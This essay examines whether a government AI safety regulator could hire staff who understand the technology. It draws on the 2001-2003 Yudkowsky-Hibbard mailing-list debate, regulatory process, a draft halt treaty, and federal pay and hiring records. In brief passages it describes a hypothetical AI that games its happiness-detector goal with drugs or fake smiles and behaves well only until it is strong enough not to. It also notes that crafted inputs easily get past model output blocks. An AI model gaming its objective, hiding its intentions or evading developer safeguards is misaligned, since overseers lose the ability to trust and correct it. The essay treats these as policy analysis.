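# Who would staff an AI safety regulator: expertise, capture and box-ticking

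## Where the question came from and how regulation is made

An AI safety regulator would be a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules on the firms that build advanced artificial intelligence, to prevent serious harm from their systems. Arguments about such bodies usually concern the content of the rules, but the people who write the rules, and those who decide whether firms have met them, may misjudge a technology they know only at second hand. If a government regulated advanced AI, would the people in charge understand it, and what would happen if they did not?

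In early October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Clayton is a former US attorney, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists his three vice chairs as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and the head of the federal personnel office. Nobody on that list made a career in AI research. Their backgrounds alone are weak evidence about the force's expertise, since agency heads are often generalists who rely on specialist staff, and Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. It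 is harder to know whether the specialists exist and would take the job.

### The debate of 2001 to 2003

Yudkowsky (2001) raised this worry before there was any AI system it could have applied to. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length proposal for building an AI with benevolent goals, contains a short section against regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit founded in July 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (His circle used "singularity" to mean the moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence.) He expected that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be "completely unworkable", because legislators would enforce whatever sounded most plausible to them.

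The reply came two years later on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list that opened in February 2000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, posted a critique of the Institute's proposals there and on a second list. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called for an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, because wealthy organisations would otherwise build AI to serve themselves. Yudkowsky (2003) answered point by point the next day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Among other things, he denied that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe.

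The thread continued for three weeks. On 26 May Hibbard sorted the options into prohibition, AI without regulation and AI with regulation, and wrote that the Institute and most members of SL4 wanted the second. He was arguing against them, but nothing in the surviving exchange contradicts his account. The first objection he listed was that government employees are too stupid to understand the designs, which he called "an ignorant prejudice". Yudkowsky meanwhile challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would help. On 29 May Hibbard sent a draft, warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

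Members of this circle distrusted government on other grounds before they argued that officials would not understand AI. Many had met on the Extropians list, an older transhumanist forum. In 1999, in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky warned that a campaign to ban one technology would end in a sweeping bill against all of them; his email signature at the time included the line "Voting for Libertarians". A year later, in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he granted that he was not keen to rely on the competence of whoever built the first AI, but thought that coercion would only make matters worse. He wrote, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". Brian Atkins, the Institute's director, raised a more practical doubt in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, wondering whether officials would sit and watch every line of code that every hacker typed. The group's earlier dislike of regulation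 does not make its claim about officials false, but it is a reason to test that claim against evidence from outside the circle.

This argument took place among transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities beyond their present limits. Max More, a leading proponent quoted in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, counts the dangers of such technologies as part of the field's subject, although the book adds that transhumanists have faith in a good result overall. Transhumanists who expected machines to outthink humans had reason to ask what those machines would do. Nearly everyone else considered the premise science fiction, and the AI programs of the day did little to change their minds. Hibbard himself thought that real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulating the research of 2003 would be counter-productive.

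The circle also had little money or power. *LIST: Singularitarians*, a 1999 notice for another mailing list, records a complaint on the Extropians list that nobody in the conversation had the resources to do anything. As late as 2010, NancyLebovitz opened a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is independent AI research likely to continue to be legal?*, by remarking that very few people took the risks seriously.

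There were exceptions. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in April 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies altogether. At a hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003, a month before Hibbard's critique, Congressman Brad Sherman asked the witnesses how long it would be until artificial intelligence surpassed human intelligence. They gave answers from 25 to 45 years, according to the summary *House Science Committee*. Sherman was still pressing the subject four years later, under the title "Creating a Successor Species" (Sherman, 2007, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*). Not all transhumanists agreed with Yudkowsky, either. James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained on a transhumanist mailing list that regulation had received too little attention. Hughes (2006), in *Re: the Singularity Summit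 and regulation of AI*, favoured moderate rules, partly to forestall calls for a complete ban.

A small academic literature followed, and LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* lists some of it. In 2010, McGinnis argued that governments should fund safe AI rather than regulate AI. In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards like those that oversee medical and social research. Scherer, in a 2015 paper, thought AI was becoming easier to regulate as large corporations and governments took over the research. The page describes several advocates of regulation as vague on the details.

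The counterparts of the SL4 subscribers today are AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and working as intended, and the staff of the laboratories that build those systems. They have access to political leaders. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a working lunch with the leaders of the G7. The staffing problem that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over has changed since 2003, when a new agency would have found hardly anyone to hire who had thought about the risk. An agency that opened now would find many such people, but a good number of them are paid by the firms it would oversee.

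### From statute to penalty

In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky pictured the regulator as Congress or a review board of elderly scientists, while Hibbard asked for an agency to monitor developers and enforce the rules. In practice, many people shape a rule. American car safety is a convenient example, since Hibbard compared the rules he wanted with those for cars and household chemicals.

Regulation starts with a statute passed by elected legislators. Their aides and the legislature's lawyers draft the text, often from language offered by agencies, companies or campaigners. A contested bill in the United States needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Under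 these constraints, legislators tend to settle a law's aim and leave out the technical details. The motor vehicle safety act of 1966 told the executive to set standards that were practicable, objective and good for safety, and left the executive to work out details such as how much force a seat belt must withstand.

That was the job of an agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its engineers, economists and lawyers write the agency rule, which binds firms as a statute does. They publish a draft, anyone may send comments, and the agency has to respond to the significant ones before it issues the final text. The White House reviews the more important drafts. Courts can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned NHTSA's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because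 the agency had not adequately explained it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge with no technical training may make the final decision on what the agency is allowed to do.

Much of the detail in regulation comes from technical standards written outside government, which specify how to build or measure something. Many of the standards for cars come from SAE International, an engineers' association whose committees include employees of the manufacturers. When NHTSA cites an SAE test procedure in a rule, the procedure becomes part of the law. Industry engineers, who may well understand the subject best, have then written part of the regulation that binds their industry.

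Firms then want to know how a general rule applies to their own product, and the agency's lawyers answer with guidance in letters and manuals. This guidance is usually not binding, but a firm that ignores it takes a risk.

Inspection varies widely between industries. Some regulators must approve a product before anyone can sell it. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA later buys some from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. Discretion, an official's freedom to use judgement where no fixed rule settles a case, matters most at the last stage, enforcement, when agency officials decide which breaches to pursue. They can order a recall or seek a fine, and the firm can fight them in court, where each side brings expert witnesses.

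"The people in charge" are therefore legislators, civil servants, engineers on standards committees, inspectors and judges, and expertise at one stage does not guarantee expertise at the next. This somewhat weakens the complaint about Congress, which did not need to understand seat belts to hand the subject to people who did. But the complaint can still hold at later stages, because a sound statute can end up with an agency that has nobody able to apply it, or with a standards committee whose only experts work for the firms.

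### Three kinds of rule

How much the staff need to know, and at which stage, depends on the form of the rule as well.

A prescriptive rule specifies the method or design a firm must use. Many building codes, for example, require builders to fit a smoke alarm in every bedroom. Whoever writes such a rule has to know that smoke alarms work and where to put them, but the inspector only has to check that they are installed. Hibbard's 2003 draft was prescriptive because it fixed the initial goal that every sufficiently powerful learning machine must have.

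A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. For example, American rules on child-resistant packaging require that at least 80 per cent of a panel of children under five fail to open the package in a ten-minute test, and that at least 90 per cent of a panel of older adults succeed. The manufacturer can use any closure that passes. The hard part is designing the test, because the rule won't protect people if the test measures the wrong thing.

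A management-based rule requires a firm to write and follow its own safety plan. A restaurant in the European Union, for example, must work out where its food could become unsafe, choose its own controls, such as a maximum fridge temperature, and keep records. Regulators use such rules when firms differ too much for one design to suit them all, or when nobody outside the firm knows enough to specify a result. Of the three kinds of rule, this is the hardest to inspect. An inspector must understand kitchens to tell a good plan from a bad one, and without that knowledge can confirm only that a plan exists and that the log has no gaps.

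### Regulators and testing institutes

Several governments have hired AI specialists without creating a regulator. A testing institute is a public body that evaluates AI models but cannot order a firm to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models for dangerous abilities, largely through agreements with the companies, and cannot stop a release. A regulator could stop one if its statute allowed. It would also need staff whom a testing institute can do without, such as inspectors, and lawyers to defend its decisions in court. A government that has recruited good testers has shown that it can attract experts to research work, but it is not yet clear whether the same people would stay to write rules and argue penalties.

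The Super Intelligence Force is neither kind of body. It has 120 days to report to the president, and its remit reportedly includes whether laboratories should be legally required to disclose security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat cited by Hindustan Times, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. A different model was under discussion over the summer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can pay more than a government department and hire from the trade it polices. An AI regulator that did the same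 would ease the shortage of expertise, but its staff would be closer to the firms.

"Bureaucratic capture" can mean capture in the strict sense, where an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can also mean box-ticking, where officials who may have no ties to the industry check whether documents and steps are complete instead of whether the system is safe.

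## The argument that rules are only as good as their authors

A regulator could be free of industry influence and still do harm, if its staff sincerely required the wrong thing. Yudkowsky expected that outcome in 2001. He wanted developers to achieve what he called "Friendliness", which an AI has if its goals are benevolent and stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. He did not number his premises, but the short section on regulation in *Creating Friendly AI* rests on four of them:

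1. Safety depends on the builders' understanding, and no list of design features captures that understanding.
2. A committee enforces whatever sounds most plausible to it.
3. The ablest researchers are in the leading projects, and they are the likeliest to get safety right.
4. No law is both checkable in court and sufficient for safety.

He concluded that he would rather trust the leading projects than a committee.

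### How well the premises hold

The claim about understanding rests on a comparison with a hypothetical law requiring modular code, which is software divided into self-contained parts so that a programmer can change one without breaking the rest. A programmer who understands the idea would write modular code without the law, and one who doesn't would write code that looks modular but probably isn't. Yudkowsky thought AI was especially prone to such imitation. Developers had advertised programs as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain, but that description fit an earthworm's brain equally well.

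Yudkowsky granted that some safety features are fairly easy to verify. Guidelines for nanotechnology, for example, asked designers to encrypt the blueprint inside any self-replicating device, so that a copying error would scramble it. But he saw no comparable way to check whether programmers had deceived themselves about the goals they were giving an AI.

Yudkowsky based his claim about committees on the proposals he had heard. Each called for some feature that was "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the laws that bind Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Officials who thought of an AI as a prisoner would see its ability to rewrite itself as a loophole and close it, although his own design depended on that ability. In 2003 he added that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. This is decent evidence of how people talk when they first encounter the subject,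 but weaker evidence about an agency that has to publish a draft, answer comments and defend its reasons in court.

The book itself weakens the claim about the ablest researchers. A few pages earlier, Yudkowsky wrote that growing computing power lowers the intelligence needed to create an AI but not the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness. With enough computing power, any good hacker could build an AI. In a reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky called the largest computers the most dangerous because people with no real understanding might use them to produce AI by brute force. The skill of the leading projects therefore protects the public only while building an AI remains about as hard as making it safe. The claim also ignores the researchers' employers. Hibbard thought that they, not the scientists, would choose an AI's goals.

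Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose observance a court could verify. That is a very high standard for a law. Seat-belt rules do not guarantee that passengers survive, yet legislators keep them because they save lives. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee because he thought a single failure could destroy the world, but a law that only made such a failure less likely would be valuable for the same reason.

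If no list of features captures safety and no court can verify what matters, both expert and ignorant officials will fail. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in his reply of 10 May, when he told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch. On that view, even an agency run by Yudkowsky would fail. The complaint about staffing depends on the other two claims, that committees fall for plausible errors and that the leading projects know better. Yudkowsky combined those two claims into a condition that a review board would have to meet.

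### The competence condition

A board could do some good, he wrote, without understanding Friendliness better than the best researchers, or even the average ones. But the field of front-runners would have to be large enough to include at least one that was "even less competent" than the board. The board would help in that case, and the remaining question would be how much chaos it caused by enforcing its ideas on all the others.

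Suppose that five independent projects run risks of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 30 per cent of a disastrous failure. The chance that all five succeed is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.56, so the chance that at least one fails is about 44 per cent. Suppose also that a review board's own method carries a 12 per cent risk. The board meets the competence condition because its risk is lower than the riskiest project's 30 per cent, but whether it does any good depends on how it uses its power.

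| What the board does | Chance that at least one project fails (%) | Chance that the safest project fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 2 |
| Imposes its own method on all five | 47 | 12 |
| Corrects only the worst project | 30 | 2 |
| Corrects one project picked at random | 44 | 4 |
| Corrects the safest project by mistake | 50 | 12 |

When the board imposes its method on every project, the harm to the four better ones slightly outweighs the help to the worst. When it corrects only the worst project, the overall risk falls by about a third. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies mainly to prescriptive rules, which would hold every project to the board's method. It is much weaker against a minimum standard that four of the five projects already meet.

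Even a prescriptive board could reduce the overall risk with a worse method than most of the projects would have used. A method with an 11 per cent chance of failure would roughly break even, and one with a 10 per cent chance would cut the overall risk to 41 per cent, although three of the five projects would have done better by themselves. The example also treats failures as independent after the board has put every project on the same method. Projects that share a method would tend to share its flaws and fail together, so the true chance of at least one failure in the example would lie between 12 and 47 per cent. The drawback would be less variety, which Yudkowsky also feared. He expected to improve his own theory with time, and thought that elevating any one theory would be "poisonous to continued progress".

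The right-hand column matters if a single project decides the outcome. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could rapidly improve itself to do so for everyone, and he expected the most capable people to build it. In that case a board does best to leave the safest project alone. But a reckless project might finish first by skipping precautions, and then a board that corrects it cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 12 per cent.

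The gain from a minimum standard depends entirely on finding the worst project. A board that picked projects at random would not reduce the overall risk. Board members can therefore know less than most of the designers, but they must be able to tell a bad design from a good one. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's disagreement in 2003 was about this ability.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard first answered by comparing AI to nuclear power. He wrote on 11 May that Americans expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and he did not claim that AI would be simpler. On 26 May he added that governments employ many very smart people, citing the scientists of the Manhattan Project and those who look for cures for diseases. These examples show that a state can attract talent to a great project of its own, but they are weaker evidence that the same scientists would spend their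 careers reviewing other people's designs.

Hibbard's better argument was about the burden of proof. Designers would have to satisfy the regulators that a design was safe, "as with any dangerous technology". An inspector who could not follow a design would refuse it, and the designer would have to explain it better or change it. The inspector would be no wiser, but the agency would hold up some safe designs when it might otherwise have approved dangerous ones. This would hurt good projects whose methods are hard to explain, which is the chaos that Yudkowsky predicted. Hibbard replied that if some smart designers refused to cooperate, others just as smart would cooperate. He thought projects that went underground would suffer from having to hide their computers and staff.

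He also proposed, in his message of 29 May, placing inspectors inside the design teams, much like today's embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside an AI company). An inspector who is present when the team makes decisions can notice doubts and shortcuts that are never written down. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about programmers who deceive themselves, as long as the inspector does not come to share the deception.

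Much of the disagreement came from different views of the danger. Hibbard worried about motives, such as a company that might build an AI to maximise profit, which an official could discover and forbid. Yudkowsky answered that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem was people doing it by accident, through definitions that did not mean what their author thought. An official can catch a bad motive without being cleverer than the designer, but has to see something the designer missed to catch an honest mistake.

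Yudkowsky doubted that enforcement could work at all. He wrote that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand his method even with their wholehearted cooperation, and he saw no chance of forcing it on someone who opposed it. He limited the argument to AIs capable of rapid self-improvement, and said he might leave other programs, even those with major social effects, to "ordinary politics". His 2001 argument therefore has little bearing on much of what legislators now call AI regulation, such as rules for software that screens job applicants.

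### A rule written by an AI researcher

Hibbard wrote his draft to answer the challenge to name one enforceable regulation. Yudkowsky had said that no proponent of AI regulation had yet met that challenge.

The draft applied to any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10¹⁵, a threshold meant to cover machines significantly more intelligent than humans and exclude most ordinary computing. Most weather models would not be covered because they do not learn, and other harmless programs could apply for an exemption. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses. A machine covered by the draft had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the quantity a learning machine tries to increase. An algorithm would measure happiness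 from people's faces, voices and body language, after experts in human behaviour had trained it on examples.

Yudkowsky objected the same day that a machine could satisfy the rule by giving people a drug that makes them euphoric, or by manufacturing quintillions of microscopic mannequins with the right expressions. The rule would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to replace human beings, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

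Hibbard disagreed, replying on 30 May that a truly intelligent machine would learn to associate happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. His reply explains why a capable machine would know what people mean by happiness, but not why it would pursue that meaning rather than the goal the draft prescribed, a high score from its happiness detector.

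By 2006 Hibbard had abandoned the method that his rule would have made compulsory. That June he told Yudkowsky that he had moved beyond a fixed, "hard-wired" recognition of happiness, and quoted his 2004 paper, which argued that it would be safer for a machine to keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions. Two days later he wrote, "I repudiate supervised learning of hard-wired values". (Supervised learning is training on labelled examples.) He still thought that long-term human happiness should be the basic value, and still considered the objection about fake smiles unfair, because he thought a superintelligence would not be so easily fooled. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argued that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, and that machines should learn them statistically.

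Yudkowsky's views changed too. In 2006 he asked people to link to a newer chapter instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. If Congress had enacted either man's 2003 ideas, it would have required developers to follow a theory that its author was about to revise.

The 2003 exchange also shows how far apart two specialists can be. Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, which he wasn't, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard retorted that this would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Hibbard would have required what Yudkowsky would have banned. A government that let an AI researcher write the rules would therefore still have had to choose the researcher, and would have needed some understanding of the subject to choose well.

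The number in the draft has held up as poorly as the method. Hibbard's limit was 10¹⁵ operations a second, 25 times the speed of his example of a large computing facility in 2003. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the draft treaty and commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One chip costing about $30,000 now nearly reaches a limit that Hibbard meant for machines far beyond human intelligence. He anticipated this kind of problem, and his list of "wild cards" that could upset his plan included Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations and human-level AI that needed only 10¹¹ operations a second.

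Hibbard's ideas about enforcement have lasted better. In the stricter of two versions, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate would cover other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes several that would likewise confine the largest projects to one central institution. One would reserve all training above 10²³ operations for a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory", and another would set the line for its own consortium at 10²⁴. These limits are on the total operations used to train a system, whereas Hibbard's was on speed. A machine running at his limit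 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Enforcing either kind of limit requires officials to find big computers, which is much easier than judging a machine's goals.

### Is judging a design easier than making one?

Hibbard's licensing scheme needs inspectors who can judge designs they could not have produced. People in many fields do this routinely. A mathematician can check in a day a proof that took its author a year, and research ethics boards approve studies that most of their members could not run. Yudkowsky likewise found a serious flaw in Hibbard's design on the day he read the draft, although by his own account he did not then have a full specification for a safe AI.

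However, finding a fault is easier than establishing that there are none. A critic needs only one bad case, while an official who approves a design has to be confident about every case, including those that no test can reach, since the machine in Yudkowsky's example behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. An inspector less skilled than the designers may therefore be able to reject a bad design but not to certify a safe one. Critics also have to convince others that a fault is real. Hibbard was a competent computer scientist who read the mannequin objection and dismissed it, and an agency that employed both him and Yudkowsky would have needed somebody else to decide between them.

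The comparison with modular code is more favourable to inspectors than Yudkowsky allowed. An experienced programmer can often expose false modularity by changing one part of a program and seeing what else breaks. The difficulty is writing a test in advance that a judge could apply without the programmer's help. Yudkowsky's alternative to regulation was informal pressure from people who could judge freely how well a project was doing, using lists of features and test problems as aids. If such people exist, a government could in principle hire them and give them discretion. A court would then have to decide whether the agency had given adequate reasons for its decision, not whether the AI was safe.

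Present-day AI has much less of a design to read. Developers set up a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and these numbers determine what the system does. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with any certainty why such a system made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. A regulator's staff would lack this knowledge, and the developers lack it too. That weakens the case for leaving safety to the leading projects, whose advantage over outsiders is greater in building these systems than in predicting them. The treaty's commentary also supports the view that faults are easier to find than to prevent. It reports that, as of late 2025, it was relatively easy to craft inputs that made the most advanced models produce output their developers were trying to block.

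### From no regulation to an international halt

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought prohibition was even less promising than regulation. He argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that Bill Joy's "relinquishment" would require a social unity that humanity does not have. Even if most nations complied, computing power would keep growing until a non-compliant state could build AI, then a faction, and finally a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the planet away from computing should first rid it of nuclear weapons as a test. Hibbard also considered prohibition impossible.

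This left Yudkowsky able only to persuade others to adopt a safe design. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce the design without government.

Yudkowsky later supported prohibition. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, at the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, base their draft treaty on that argument. He is not one of its authors, but it describes what such a moratorium would involve.

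Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

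A halt of this kind avoids most of the 2001 argument. Nobody has to define a safe design, so it does not matter that no list of features captures one. Inspectors can count chips and operations, and a court can check their figures. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training. The law does not have to guarantee a Friendly AI either, as long as it stops everyone from building a dangerous one. The trust in the leading projects has also disappeared. Nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, they write, "including regulators or an international standards body". Yudkowsky's low opinion of officials could survive his change of policy, because a halt mostly requires them to stop a technology rather than judge it.

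The old objection that some states won't comply remains, and the treaty's answer to it depends on the chip industry. Training frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Hibbard had already noted in 2003 that chips are widely available but chip factories are not. Scher and colleagues accept that covert state projects could still defeat the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

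Officials would still have to make some hard judgements under a halt. The draft's technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, pause permitted training runs that showed worrying abilities, grant exemptions for uses such as medicine, and decide which research to prohibit. It could hardly avoid restricting research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without seeking approval. The technical body would need staff who understood AI research well enough to distinguish a forbidden advance in training from a permitted medical application.

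Someone would eventually have to decide whether the halt could end. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest the conditions might include a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years and an established consensus that its methods work. The officials who accepted that evidence would be approving the construction of a superintelligence, and the doubts Yudkowsky raised about committees in 2001 would fully apply to them.

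## Whether governments can hire and keep AI researchers

Yudkowsky assumed in 2001 that the people who understood AI would work in the leading projects and not as government officials. Whether governments can hire and keep such people depends on four conditions. Enough qualified people must exist, they must accept what a government pays, and the politicians in charge must be willing to appoint them. Once appointed, they must keep their posts, with enough authority to make the posts worth having.

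The fullest record concerns a small American testing institute. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

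### Enough qualified people

An agency that tests AI models can recruit from a wider group than AI safety specialists, who probably numbered a few thousand worldwide at most in 2025. A NIST recruiting notice asked for AI research engineers and scientists, but also software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and people experienced in measurement. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the agency needs a biologist as much as it needs a machine learning researcher.

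Governments also shrink the pool of candidates with their own hiring rules. CAISI requires American citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's careers page, and many of the AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. EU institutions generally hire only EU citizens, which since Brexit has excluded most of the Britons who trained at Google DeepMind in London. Such rules have a reason where the work involves state secrets, but they exclude people who could do the job.

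An agency without experts also finds it hard to recognise one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in specialists during an AI emergency, found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate candidates quickly. It warned too that agencies could bid against each other for the same few people.

Britain dealt with the difficulty of judging candidates by first hiring a few people whom other researchers already respected. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took over the government's new AI taskforce in mid-2023, he reported that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher. He recruited well-known academics and laboratory staff, who could then judge later applicants. The taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

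There are enough qualified people to staff a testing institute. Nobody has yet tried to staff a regulator with several hundred inspectors who can follow a developer's reasoning, and several countries would probably be recruiting at once. The shortage inside government is easier to document. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says policymakers' briefings on frontier AI are infrequent and "sanitized" because the government has too few experts to prepare better ones.

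### What governments and laboratories pay

AI companies pay researchers far more than the federal government does. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often receive twice the maximum pay for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. The usual federal maximum was $195,200 in 2025, so these multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000.

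| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US federal employee, usual maximum (2025) | $195,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| EU AI Office, technology specialist at the lowest grade (2024) | about €48,000 before allowances |
| AI company, new PhD (2025, from the Federation's multiple) | about $390,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher (2025, from the Federation's multiple) | about $976,000 or more |

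The company figures include shares and bonuses, and the European salary is subject to a low EU tax instead of national income tax, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But adjusting for these differences would not close the gap. Governments cannot match the highest offers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. The gap also predates the present boom. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid its research director Ilya Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016.

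Researchers' shares in AI companies may be a bigger obstacle to hiring them than salary. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who holds shares in an AI company may have to sell them or avoid work on that company's models. The Institute for Law & AI points out that selling makes little sense for someone joining for a few months, and that restrictions on later employment can outlast a short appointment by years. A government can't simply waive these rules, because an official who holds a developer's shares and decides whether its model is safe has the conflict of interest the rules exist to prevent.

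Complaints about pay come from both sides of American politics. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, lists three barriers to hiring AI talent in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026): uncompetitive wages, burdensome procedures, and low-prestige jobs with what it calls "DEI-infused processes", meaning diversity requirements. Its proposals include special salary authorities and a reserve of technologists who would serve without giving up their private careers. The reserve would ease the pay problem, but its members would work for the government and the industry at the same time.

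Yet some researchers do accept government jobs. Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, took a post at the American institute in 2024, and Collin Burns agreed to join from Anthropic in 2026. Both could have earned far more elsewhere. People who think the technology is dangerous may take a pay cut to work on it, and government offers access to classified information that no company can match. An institute that needs a few dozen such people can find them among the minority for whom money is not decisive, but a large regulator would also have to recruit people for whom it is.

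The institute's budget limits hiring more than the salary cap does. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If it spent the whole budget on salaries at the federal maximum, with nothing left for computers, benefits or rent, it could employ 51 people. At the industry rate for a new PhD, it could employ about 25. The British institute's top salary, about $190,000 at 2025 exchange rates, was no higher than the American maximum, but Britain still assembled one of the largest technical teams in any government, largely because ministers gave the institute the money to hire more people.

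### Whom politicians appoint

Christiano is the clearest case of a government appointing a deep expert. At OpenAI he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers they prefer. Developers used this method to turn raw language models into usable assistants. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and started the frontier-model testing project that became METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

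His appointment drew opposition before the government announced it. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing human extinction, would compromise the agency's objectivity. One source alleged that the department had rushed his hiring.

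The evidence for a revolt is thin. It comes from "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge, and the article names no employee who objected and does not say that its sources worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told the publication that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks the president had set, such as assessing chemical and biological risks. But Kaushik also understood why measurement scientists would be apprehensive about evaluating hypothetical risks, and said it would be a shame if the agency lost some of its best people over one appointment. The reported objections were to Christiano's allegiances and the speed of his hiring, and nobody in the article disputes his knowledge of AI.

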